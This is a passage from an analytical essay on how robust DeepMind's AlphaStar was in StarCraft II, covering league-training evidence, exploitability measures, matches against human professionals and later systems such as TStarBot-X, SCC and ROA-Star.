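where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of *M*³ counts the three-step routes that lead from a player back to itself, and every cycle appears three times, once for each member.

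Across all three races, Vinyals and colleagues found around 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and around 200 that involved only main agents. The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because far more groups of three contain an exploiter. The league had 888 players, according to Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*. If about 264 of them were copies of main agents, as the saving interval implies, the comparison looks like this:

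| | Possible groups of three | Cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 3.0 million | about 200 | 0.007% |
| At least one exploiter | 113 million | about 3,000,000 | 2.6% |

The raw counts differ by a factor of 15,000 and the shares by a factor of about 400, which is still large. Strong cycles among main agents were clearly rare. For comparison, if a coin flip decided which player in each pair was stronger, 25% of all groups would be cycles.

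The 70% threshold excludes weaker cycles. Successive copies of a main agent may be too closely matched for either to win 70% of the time, so they could form a cycle in which each beats the next 60% of the time, and it would not be counted.

The larger total also combines harmless cycles with worrying ones. Three specialised exploiters that beat one another in a circle are no threat to the main agents. But there could also be a cycle in which a new main agent beats its older copy, the older copy beats an exploiter, and the exploiter beats the new main agent. In that case the new agent has lost a defence its predecessor had. The Protoss results suggest this was uncommon, but the published totals don't separate the two kinds of cycle.

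Later analyses of the league also found a mostly clear ranking, with some exceptions. Omidshafiei and colleagues grouped players with similar results and removed the three weakest groups, which came from early training. The rest formed a series of progressively stronger agents, plus one outlier that clearly beat several of the groups. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reports that most relations in the league were dominance relations, with a significant cyclic component.

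### Strategies kept out of the league

The third piece of evidence uses the 17 agents with hand-picked human strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league. It trained these *validation agents* in a separate run without exploiters and gave each a fixed *z* to follow. A strategy counted as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games against it, and the proportion of beaten strategies rose steadily during training. (The figure's caption describes validation agents beating main agents, but the axis label and the paper's conclusion show that it means the reverse.)

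This measure is better evidence of robustness than wins over old training partners, but its threshold is low, since winning 81 of 160 games counts as much as winning all of them. A cannon rush that succeeds 45% of the time would count as beaten, even though that success rate would be a very good result for a human much weaker than AlphaStar in a normal game.

The main agents also became stronger overall, which should raise their win rate against any fixed opponent. A better economy and better unit control can make up for a poor response to a rush. Testing the response itself would require opponents that get better at rushing as the main agents improve.

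The main agents may already have encountered strategies like those of the validation agents, even though the validation agents themselves were new to them. Main agents often trained with a *z* drawn at random from human games, so they could face similar openings in self-play. The validation agents also never trained against the league's main agents, so they had no opportunity to search for the main agents' flaws.

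### Why the main exploiters declined

The main exploiters were trained to find flaws in the main agents. Their ratings fell over the 44 days while the main agents' ratings rose, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

However, these ratings came from games against the whole league. A main exploiter that beats the current main agents with a strange rush but loses to most other players may have a low rating even though it has found a serious flaw. Its win rate against the main agents it trained to beat would be more informative.

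Even if those win rates also fell, it could be because the main agents became harder to exploit or because the exploiters became worse at searching for flaws. Each main exploiter has at most 4 × 10⁹ steps before its next reset. As the main agents improve, the exploiter has to spend more of those steps catching up against their past versions, which leaves fewer for finding flaws in the current ones.

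Suppose a well-executed rush beats the main agent 80% of the time throughout training. On day 5, an exploiter might need 2 × 10⁹ steps to learn the rush. By day 40, the main agent punishes clumsy attempts more severely, so learning the rush takes 6 × 10⁹ steps. The later exploiter runs out of training time before it learns the rush, and its rating is lower as a result. But the main agent is no safer against a human who already knows how to execute the rush.

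To tell the explanations apart, researchers could freeze a main agent from day 10 and another from day 44, then train exploiters against each for one, three and ten times the usual number of steps. The gap between the exploiters' results against the two agents should mostly close with extra training if the exploiters simply needed more of it, but should remain if the later agent is harder to exploit.

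A lasting gap could still mean that the exploiters were stuck. To check, the researchers could train a known flaw into a late main agent, such as ignoring cannons near its base, and see whether ordinary exploiters find it. If they don't, their failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that none exist. Vinyals and colleagues report neither experiment. However, Tencent's finding that exploiters with specific goals discover more weaknesses suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed some.

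### A league without paper

All four measures can improve while an agent becomes easier to exploit, if nobody in the league uses the strategy that would beat it. Imagine a rock-paper-scissors league in which no player ever chooses paper. The main agent saves four versions, which play rock 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the time and otherwise play scissors. If one version plays rock with probability *r* and another with probability *r*′, the first earns on average

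*r*(1 − *r*′) − (1 − *r*)*r*′ = *r* − *r*′.

The version that plays more rock always has the advantage, so there can be no cycles.

The league also has three validation players, which play rock 10%, 40% and 90% of the time. The league's exploiters can play only rock and scissors, so their best strategy is to always play rock, which earns 1 − *r*. A new player that always plays paper earns 2*r* − 1.

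| Version | Plays rock | Validation players beaten | Best exploiter earns | Paper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 of 3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | 2 of 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 |

The main agent's true exploitability, the larger of the last two columns, goes from 0.8 to 0.5, then to 0.6, and finally to 1, the worst possible value. Yet the league is a success by every internal measure. Each new version takes over the whole equilibrium and beats all earlier ones, the validation results improve, and the exploiters decline. The exploiters decline because the agent has become harder to beat with rock and scissors, but this does not protect it against paper.

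AlphaStar's league had a far wider range of strategies than the example, and a StarCraft II player can scout and adapt. The example shows that these four measures could not have detected such a gap in the league, but it doesn't show that the league had one.

In a less artificial example, Omidshafiei and colleagues compared seven versions of AlphaGo and found a perfect ranking with no cycles. They then studied Go on a 3 × 3 board, creating a varied set of programs with the same method as Czarnecki and colleagues, and found strong cycles. The different board sizes make the comparison imperfect, but the researchers stress that the behavior of agents trained to win reflects their training more than the underlying game.

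### Training an attacker against a frozen agent

A more direct way to measure an agent's exploitability is to train a new opponent to exploit it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Approximate Exploitability* for games too large for an exact calculation. Researchers freeze the agent's policy, so that the agent is part of the opponent's environment. They then train the opponent by reinforcement learning and measure its results in new games.

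The result is only a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a Protoss attacker wins 80% of its games against a frozen Protoss agent. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game. The value of such a symmetrical match is 0, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. If the attacker wins half its games, the bound is 0, which holds for any agent.

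Timbers and colleagues checked their estimates against the exact answer in two small games with hidden information, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a much larger poker game, these attackers found only 69% of it against an opponent that always calls, while a simple method designed for poker found 99%. The size of the bound therefore depends on the attacker as well as the agent.

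Ordinary matches can underestimate exploitability even more. Timbers and colleagues had a nearly unexploitable Leduc program play a weak learning agent. The program won only 30% of what a best response would have earned.

In their chess experiment, the attacker learned to beat an agent from an early stage of training but not a later version, apparently because it never won a game against the later version and so had nothing to learn from. The search failed even though the later agent was beatable, since that agent couldn't defeat the stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish. AlphaStar's main exploiters faced a milder form of this problem, because they started from human play and could practise against older main agents first.

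In Go, the attacker succeeded against an agent that had won every game against two other Go programs. The attacker steered the game to an almost full board where the agent predicted a win with high confidence but lost under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win. Letting the agent search further ahead made the exploit slower to learn but did not prevent it.

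Timbers and colleagues suggest that the amount of training an attacker needs is informative. A chess agent that loses to one brilliant line of play is, in the strict sense, as exploitable as one that always resigns, but much harder to beat in practice. For AlphaStar, a graph of the attacker's win rate against its training time would be more useful than a single number.

Their own method could not simply be applied to StarCraft II, because it calculates the exact probability of each possible hidden situation. The exploiters' learning algorithm doesn't need that calculation. Training one attacker for ten days on 32 TPUs, the number each league agent used, would have taken about 2% of the league's total TPU time.

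Vinyals and colleagues do not report training a best response to a fixed copy of AlphaStar Final, the version that reached Grandmaster. They did train best responses to ten fixed league exploiters, but only to compare learning algorithms. The main exploiters came closest to such a test, but they had less than a day between resets and trained against main agents that were still learning.

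## Results and failures against human players

Human opponents could use strategies that no agent in the league used and that the league's own measures therefore could not detect. AlphaStar played people on four occasions: two private matches against professionals in December 2018, a live game in January 2019, anonymous games on Battle.net that summer, and public games at a fan convention in November. It won most of the games with known results, but the conditions varied greatly, as did the opponents' chances of finding a flaw.

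### Ten wins in December 2018

AlphaStar beat both TLO and MaNa 5–0. The matches used an old version of StarCraft II and a single map, Catalyst LE, and were all Protoss against Protoss, the only match-up AlphaStar could play at the time (Synced, 2019).

That match-up handicapped TLO, who plays Zerg professionally. DeepMind put his Protoss play at Grandmaster level, but Jeffrey reports in *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* that TLO admitted he lacked the skill to use the race effectively. MaNa was a much harder test. He specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the world's ten strongest Protoss players. The agents he faced had also trained for an extra week.

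AlphaStar had no camera to move and could observe everything in sight of its units at once. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said this was mostly to save computing power, because camera movements make a game two to three times longer for the agent. The interface also marked the positions of cloaked units, which humans see only as a faint, easily missed shimmer.

Some of AlphaStar's play looked poor by human standards. PCGamesN noted that in the games against TLO, it repeatedly attacked up ramps, did not wall off its base early, and built far more workers than usual. Human players avoid fighting up a ramp because the ramp squeezes their army into a narrow space and they can't see what is at the top. AlphaStar won all five games anyway, so a move that looks like a blunder to an expert is not necessarily a weakness.

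Each professional faced a different agent in every game, so neither had much opportunity to search for real weaknesses. MaNa said afterwards that the match had shown him how much his own play relies on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. The 10–0 score is good evidence that these agents, with the advantages described above, were strong against an opponent meeting them for the first time, but it is little evidence of how they would do against an opponent who had played them before.

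### How MaNa won the live game

In January, MaNa played an eleventh agent, a prototype that had to move a camera and had trained for seven days. The agent started well. MaNa then used a flying transport called a Warp Prism to drop Immortals, which are slow, heavily armoured walkers, in AlphaStar's base.

AlphaStar turned its whole army around to defend. MaNa picked up the Immortals in the Warp Prism, a transport aircraft, and flew them out of sight, and AlphaStar's army set off again. When the Warp Prism returned, the army turned back. MaNa repeated this several times and AlphaStar kept responding the same way, so a single transport kept its army from attacking. A human player would normally leave some defenders at home or build a Phoenix, an aircraft that can chase down a transport.

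The delay gave MaNa time to prepare. Spectators noted that AlphaStar had three bases to his two, so it had the resources to build more advanced units. But it kept building Stalkers, its basic ground unit, and neglected weapon upgrades. MaNa assembled a large, upgraded army with many Immortals, which are especially effective against Stalkers, and won the decisive battle. He later called this failure to invest in advanced units the worst aspect of AlphaStar's play.

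Defending a base under attack was sensible the first time, but AlphaStar kept responding the same way after this had achieved nothing. Its network had a memory that could in principle have recorded the repetition, but the agent had evidently not learned during training to act on it.

Korzekwa considers three explanations: the prototype couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained too briefly, or AlphaStar had always had easily exploitable flaws and MaNa took six games to find one. He mainly blames the camera and the short training. The prototype seemed less able than the December agents to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. It had also trained for only as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa.

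DeepMind's own figures weaken both of these points. After the December matches, DeepMind trained two new agents against the existing league, one with the camera and one without. The camera agent was almost as strong as the other, and exceeded 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal scale. An agent may well learn more from a week against a finished league than from a week in one that is just starting, so the comparison with TLO's opponents probably exaggerates how undertrained the prototype was.

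However, those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents. If none of them harassed with a transport as MaNa did, an agent could be rated above 7,000 and still have no defence against that tactic. The camera could also matter little in most games but a lot when an opponent attacks in two places.

The explanation Korzekwa favours least, that the flaw was there all along, therefore deserves more weight than he gives it. He does not dismiss it, noting that nobody outside DeepMind knew whether any league agent had learned such harassment, and that suspected AlphaStar games from the following summer contained similar failures. The summer agents had trained for longer but also used a camera, so their failures are evidence against short training as the whole explanation but do not rule out the camera. Harassing the December agents in the same way would have tested for the flaw directly,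 but DeepMind does not report doing this. Silver said it was hard to tell whether the cause was the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents.

### Did AlphaStar win by speed?

In its January announcement, DeepMind attributed the December wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of how he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of *effective* actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

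Averages don't show when the actions happen, so Korzekwa went through the replay of MaNa's second game to see what each player was doing when acting fastest.

| Second game | MaNa | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Average APM | 270 | 180 |
| Highest APM over five seconds | 615 | 495 |
| Activity at that moment | Switching between his workers and main building, early in the game | Directing individual units in a battle |

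MaNa's burst had almost no effect on the game. AlphaStar's came in the fight that probably decided it.

Korzekwa then measured bursts in 15 games between human professionals. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, where he found no clear case above about 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders to the base. One professional won a game with a combat peak of 215. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, with no wasted clicks. Its combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa.

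These figures depend on Korzekwa's judgement of what counted as combat. He is not an expert player, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. Still, the difference is large enough to support his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the match. MaNa also thought mechanics (the control of units) had decided the match, because the games contained few crucial decisions.

According to Vinyals, this version could average at most 600 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. *Take That, Humans!*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in November 2019, mistakenly says that the agent's APM was unlimited. Under the five-second limit, however, the agent could take 50 actions and use most of them in a single second. It could also act less during quiet periods and save those actions for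 battle.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, based partly on the high internal rating of the agent that used a camera. Comparing that agent with the others gives some evidence about the camera's effect, but it can't show how much speed contributed, because none of the agents compared was held to human speed in combat.

Speed may also have made the agents less versatile. In a later experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained Protoss agents under different action limits. The limit they chose for the final system gave a rating of 1,540 Elo, compared with 1,411 when it was doubled and 1,392 when it was removed. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, while cutting it to a tenth lowered the rating by 395. They suggest that the faster agents focused more on refining unit control and less on learning varied strategies. That would fit MaNa's complaint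 about an agent that tried to win with Stalkers alone, although the experiment used a different version of AlphaStar and had no human opponents.

### Tighter limits for the online games

The version of AlphaStar that played on Battle.net could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 actions per minute (APM). DeepMind counted selecting units, giving an order and choosing its target as one action, although the game's APM counter may record three. Moving the camera also counted as an action, but the game's counter does not include it.

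The camera showed a small rectangle of the map. For enemy units outside it, the agent received their owner and position but not their type, and it received no information about cloaked units there. It could place new buildings only within the camera's view. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still differed from a human player in some ways. It could select its own units anywhere on the map and target locations outside the camera's view more accurately than a person can. It also received some information that humans have to remember or infer, such as an enemy's armour upgrades. Within the camera's view, it aimed slightly less precisely than a human because it had to choose a point on a fixed grid.

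With the camera restriction, an agent trained only to imitate humans won 87% of its games against the Elite built-in opponent, compared with 96% without it.

Two delays slowed the agent's reactions. About 110 milliseconds passed between an event appearing in the game and the agent's action taking effect. More importantly, the agent chose how long to wait before it next observed the game. If it chose two seconds and an attack began just afterwards, it detected the attack late.

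The game also reports effective actions per minute, a count meant to exclude redundant commands. The table compares AlphaStar Final with human players on Battle.net. The peak is the rate that players stayed below for 99.9% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, peak | Humans, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
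| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar averaged slightly more actions per minute (APM) than the humans but had lower peaks. The human peaks call for the same caution as MaNa's, because Zerg players can produce many units by holding down one key, which probably explains a human maximum of 4,166 APM. The suspected AlphaStar replays that Korzekwa examined in the summer of 2019 are better evidence. They peaked at around 380 APM, outside combat.

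TLO found the new version's control excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically do, and said that it no longer noticed everything when he attacked in several places. He had advised DeepMind on the limits and is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, so his approval is informed but not independent. Some opponents were less convinced. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, a reprint of *Nature*'s October 2019 news report, Garisto writes that players who watched the replays noticed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human. The limits removed most of AlphaStar's speed advantage but left it with some advantage in precision.

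### Ninety games on Battle.net

Each of the three final agents played 30 games. Their ratings and wins, overall and against each race, were as follows.

| AlphaStar's race | MMR | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

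All three ratings are at Grandmaster level, and together they put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The supervised agents had an average rating of 3,699.

Thirty games leave a lot of room for luck. If an agent wins a share *p* of *n* games, a standard 95% range for its true win rate (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *k*²/*n*), with *k* = 1.96.

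For 18 wins in 30 games, the range is 42% to 75%, so the Terran and Zerg agents could have been losing slightly more often than they won against opponents of this standard, or winning three games out of four. For the Protoss agent, the range is 66% to 93%. The results against individual races are even less certain. The Protoss agent won all four of its games against Terran, but four games are too few to show that it had mastered that match-up.

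The same uncertainty applies to the ratings. In Blizzard's model, as Vinyals and colleagues describe it, a player with rating *r* beats an opponent with rating *r*′ with a probability of approximately

Φ((*r* − *r*′)/568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 144 points corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. If all 30 opponents had had the same rating, win rates between 42% and 75% would correspond to a span of about 500 points. The Terran agent's rating is then uncertain by about 250 points in either direction, and its 213-point lead over the Zerg agent could easily be chance.

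To check their calculation, the researchers also worked out TLO's rating from his latest 200 games. Battle.net's average for him was 6,336, higher than the rating of any of the three agents. Under the model, AlphaStar would have a 46% chance of beating a player with that rating when it played Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. These chances are much lower than its 5–0 win over TLO in December 2018 might suggest, but TLO was playing an unfamiliar race in that match.

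DeepMind kept the matches as close to ordinary online play as it could. AlphaStar played only against people who had opted in, as most players did. Battle.net chose the opponents, and AlphaStar had no information about their identities. It played on four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard had introduced the other three as replacements a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain the agents. Human players could also exclude up to three maps.

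Keeping AlphaStar anonymous was difficult. An earlier version, after 27 days of league training, played on one account per race. Players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind stopped that evaluation while the ratings were still rising. For the final agents, DeepMind used several accounts each and drew their starting ratings from the range estimated for the earlier version.

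This procedure measures ordinary strength well. But opponents had almost no chance to study the agent and come back with a plan, so the games do not directly measure exploitability, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

The results suggest indirectly that few players beat AlphaStar by finding a winning trick by accident. Its win rate rose and fell with the rating gap much as the rating model predicts, and so did that of strong human players. If much weaker opponents had regularly found such a trick, AlphaStar should have lost to them more often than predicted. But Battle.net mostly pairs players of similar strength, which limits this evidence, and a player who knew they were facing AlphaStar could have searched for a trick on purpose.

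### What went wrong in the games it lost

The final agents lost 29 of their 90 games. DeepMind published all the replays, but most descriptions of AlphaStar's failures come from players who picked out striking games, so these descriptions show which kinds of error occurred but not how often.

The opponent did little to cause several of the errors. In the suspected AlphaStar games of summer 2019, Korzekwa saw the program wall itself in, stick with failing plans, and crowd its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach an enemy unit that the opponent had cleverly placed. These games were played before DeepMind published its results, so it is unclear which version played them. The accounts were probably not using the supervised agents, though, because they won 90–95% of their games early on and reached Grandmaster.

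The Dutch streamer Lowko beat one such opponent. Near the end, when it had clearly lost, it lifted its buildings into the air and flew workers into his base to attack his units. This may be less of a malfunction than it looks, because AlphaStar's training did not penalize longer games, so keeping its last buildings out of reach did not reduce its reward. When Lowko watched the replay, he saw that the opponent had never used control groups, the shortcut keys experienced players use to select their units.

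Other failures depended on the opponent's strategy. The final Protoss agent lost to a cannon rush when its workers could not reach a cannon that the opponent had placed between two Pylons. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, a StarCraft professional, was impressed by AlphaStar overall but described a game that it lost to an unorthodox all-aircraft army. Such an army has an obvious weakness, because a player who sees it coming can build units that are good at shooting upwards. AlphaStar either found out too late or did not respond well.

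Weak scouting would explain a late response and would also help an opponent who hides cannons near the base. But these accounts do not show how often AlphaStar scouted or what it did with the information. Better scouting would not have helped in the January game, where the prototype had repeatedly seen the Warp Prism and still did not adapt.

Spectators also pointed to poor walls at the entrance to the base and difficulty moving on to advanced units late in the game. One viewer of a long game between AlphaStar's Terran agent and a Zerg player said the agent repeatedly chased small groups of Zerglings and left a base undefended. This is one person's account of a single replay, but it resembles the January game, in which AlphaStar also took the same bait each time its opponent offered it.

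This evidence would be stronger with a review of the 29 losses that recorded, for each, whether AlphaStar had seen the decisive threat, when it changed its army in response, and whether it was already behind for ordinary reasons. That would separate losses caused by gaps in AlphaStar's strategy from those in which a Grandmaster opponent simply played better.

### The BlizzCon games

On 1 and 2 November 2019, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention in California, could play against AlphaStar. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* called it nearly impossible to beat, and *Take That, Humans!* described players queuing to be "walloped". These players knew they were facing AlphaStar, whereas its opponents on Battle.net were not supposed to know. A full set of results could have shown whether that knowledge helped, but there seems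 to be no reliable record of the scores. A few minutes at a convention booth also gave players little chance to find and practise an exploit.

### How players and researchers judged it

The professionals DeepMind quoted in October 2019 mostly praised AlphaStar. TLO thought it was very good at assessing its position and knowing when to fight or retreat. Kelazhur admired its unusual style and said it was as fast as the best professionals. MaNa enjoyed the games under the new limits but could still spot weaknesses. All three had advised DeepMind, which gives MaNa's criticism more weight.

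Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then the top player in the UK, was more disappointed. He said AlphaStar often did not make the most efficient strategic decisions.

Researchers also disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University told *Nature* that he had not expected AI to become "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft so soon. Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who had reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication, called AlphaStar the strongest AI system for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close" to a world champion. He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

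Churchill's assessment fits the results better. AlphaStar's ratings were far above those of nearly all players but below TLO's. Its losses to an all-air army and an awkwardly placed cannon are the kind of failure Churchill had in mind. His view is also consistent with TLO's praise, because an agent can judge ordinary battles very well and still respond badly to an unusual plan.

According to Scientific American, DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete, although AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player. Silver indicated that the laboratory might stop there. DeepMind left it largely to others to find out whether further training could fix the remaining weaknesses.

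## Later StarCraft II systems and the causes of the remaining weaknesses

Three later systems changed AlphaStar's league training in ways that help explain why AlphaStar's agents stayed beatable. TStarBot-X and SCC, both from 2020, tried to make the league's strategies more varied. ROA-Star, from 2023, gave its exploiters specific strategies to practise and rewarded its agents for scouting. If one of these changes makes an agent harder to exploit, AlphaStar was probably weaker for lacking it. This inference is uncertain, though, because all three systems trained on one map and one match-up, with much less computing power than DeepMind had.

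| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-up in the league | All three races | Zerg against Zerg | Terran against Terran | Protoss against Protoss |
| Maps | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human replays | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 | 120,938 |
| League training | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days | 50 days |
| Main agent's training steps per second | 50,000 | about 6,700 | about 800 | about 11,000 |

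### Too little variety among the exploiters

Han and colleagues, who built TStarBot-X at Tencent, first copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could, but their main agent soon settled on early attacks with Zerglings or Roaches.

Resetting the exploiters was part of the problem. On Tencent's hardware, a main exploiter's full run of 4 × 10⁹ steps would have taken more than ten days. With shorter runs, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never resets, and the gap widened as training went on. They also started from a weaker supervised policy than DeepMind's. Tencent's policy lost some games to players in the Platinum rank, while DeepMind's had reached Diamond, the next rank up.

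The researchers first gave the exploiters different starting points. They fine-tuned the supervised policy on six sets of human games, each featuring one unit, upgrade or strategy, such as Lurkers, Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. An exploiter that starts from the Mutalisk policy doesn't have to discover Mutalisks by chance.

They also introduced the *adaptive evolutionary exploiter*, which can continue from one of its own saved versions when its run ends, instead of starting again from human play. The saved version must beat the current main agent in 20% to 50% of games, and if several qualify, the exploiter takes the one closest to 50%. For example, if three saved versions win 60%, 48% and 5% of the time, training continues from the second, because the first is already a serious threat and the third is unlikely to recover. Each version can serve as a starting point only once,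 and if none qualifies, the exploiter returns to its supervised policy.

The full league had one main agent and eight exploiters, and saved 583 models over 57 days. In shorter, week-long runs, the new exploiters raised the relative population performance (RPP) of the whole league only slightly above that of the copied AlphaStar league. The gain was clear when Han and colleagues compared only the main agents, which play humans. The new exploiters also used a much wider range of units and upgrades.

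TStarBot-X won 35 of its 36 games against four human players. Two of them were Master players, one rank below Grandmaster, and lost all 24 of their games. They played Zerg, although they specialised in other races. The other two were Grandmasters, who won one of their 12 games.

Variety does not fully explain this record. The researchers also wrote rules for a few situations, such as constructing anti-air technology after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained the main agent to follow them. For the last 15 days, they added a penalty that kept the main agent's opening four minutes close to those of its previous saved version. The penalty clearly sped up improvement in the full run and in the week-long tests.

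One weakness also remained despite the extra variety. The Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was "not good at multitasking and counter-multitasking", meaning that it struggled to attack in several places at once and to cope with an opponent who did. MaNa had beaten AlphaStar's prototype with similar pressure. Exploiters that differ mainly in the units they build do not necessarily give a main agent practice against such attacks.

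DeepMind's larger league did not guarantee variety in its main agents either. Han and colleagues counted the units that AlphaStar's final Zerg agent built against human Zerg players in the published replays. In those six games, it built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens. Its full repertoire may be broader than such a small sample shows, but it used a few more unit types against the other two races.

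Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, tried a different way of directing exploiters. Their system, StarCraft Commander, came from the Beijing company inspir.ai. The main agent's win rate against a version of itself without a plan ranged from 35% to 65%, depending on which human plan *z* they told it to follow. The plans with the highest win rates were promising attacks.

The method, *agent branching*, starts each new exploiter as a copy of the current main agent. The exploiter then receives one *z*, or a small set of them, and earns rewards for following the plan as well as for winning. Because it already plays as well as the main agent, it can use its training time to specialise.

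Their example is the reaper rush, an early Terran raid with soldiers who can jump cliffs. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty discovering this rush and executing it well. Branched exploiters learned it, and the main agent then learned to stop it, including when humans tried it. This directly supports the idea that AlphaStar's exploiters could miss a well-known attack. However, Wang and colleagues do not report win rates for the rush with and without branching.

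SCC also trained three main agents, starting them at different times. Two began from the same supervised policy but developed different styles because each faced a different league during training. This gave the league more varied opponents and made it harder for human players to prepare, because the researchers picked one of the three at random for each test game.

| Human opponent | Rating (MMR) | Day of SCC's training | SCC's result |
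|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,800 | 23 | 5–0 |
| Master | 5,000 | 30 | 4–1 |
| Grandmaster | 5,500 | 39 | 3–2 |
| Grandmaster | 5,200 | 47 | 5–0 |

In some of these games, the researchers asked the players to use *cheese*, risky tricks that work mainly by surprise, and they report that SCC handled them well. On 21 June 2020, SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Against TIME, it massed Vikings, which are aircraft that can land and fight on the ground. Humans seldom use this strategy, but some players adopted it after the match.

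Four wins are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 51% to 100%, and neither professional had time to study the agents. SCC also had no explicit cap on its actions per minute (APM). Its average APM rose during training from 250 to about 400, with peaks below 1,000. Wang and colleagues consider this speed comparable to that of top human players, while ROA-Star's developers say it is far above human speed. As with AlphaStar's 2018 matches, the wins do not show how much of the advantage came from strategy.

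### Exploiters that stop finding flaws

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar and found that its exploiters became less effective against the main agent as training continued. They suspected this was because the exploiters had become worse at finding flaws, rather than because the main agent had few left. Late in training, an exploiter has to beat a strong opponent while searching an enormous space of strategies without guidance on where to look.

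ROA-Star guides most of its exploiters in their search for weaknesses. The researchers grouped human games by build order and sampled evenly from the groups to get 193 different plans *z*. During training, the league keeps running averages of how often the main agent wins when assigned each plan and how far its actual build order departs from that plan.

*Exploitative exploiters* each receive a plan from the 10% of plans with the highest win rates. They start as copies of the current main agent and practise only that plan until their next reset. They can therefore refine their unit control in an already strong strategy, and may expose errors in how the main agent fights against it.

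*Explorative exploiters* receive a plan from the 15% of plans that the main agent follows least accurately. They start from the supervised policy and look for weaknesses in the main agent's strategy. At each reset, an exploiter has a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative, and a 20% chance of playing without a plan, as AlphaStar's exploiters did.

Teaching an agent a rare plan required a new reward. AlphaStar's edit-distance reward compares the whole build order with the plan, so an agent can score well by building the common items and leaving out the important one. The purpose of one 17-item plan is to build a hidden Stargate, which produces aircraft, and use it to make four Void Rays. An agent that never builds the Stargate can't make the Void Rays, but it can still complete the other 12 items and have an edit distance of only 5.

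ROA-Star's explorative exploiters instead earn a reward for each correct item until the first mistake. In this example, the reward stops after five items, just before the missing Stargate. Training also adds the term

−log π(*m* | *s*, *z*),

where *m* is the action that builds the first missing item. Making this term smaller raises the probability of that action. The agent thus repeats the part of the plan it has learned and gets a push towards the next step.

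The researchers tested this on six unusual plans. After 4 × 10⁸ training steps, exploiters using AlphaStar's reward never completed the final item of any plan in sequence. With the new method, agents that had completed the earlier items completed the final one 50% to 80% of the time. This shows that adding plans to AlphaStar's league with the existing reward would not have been enough to produce specialists in these strategies. It doesn't measure what AlphaStar's own exploiters could do, because they received no plans.

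Huang and colleagues also measured how varied the exploiters were. Every saved exploiter played 100 games against the same opponent, and the researchers recorded the units and technologies it used. They calculated a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of exploiters, put the results in a matrix, and took its determinant. For two exploiters with similarity *q*, this is

1 − *q*²,

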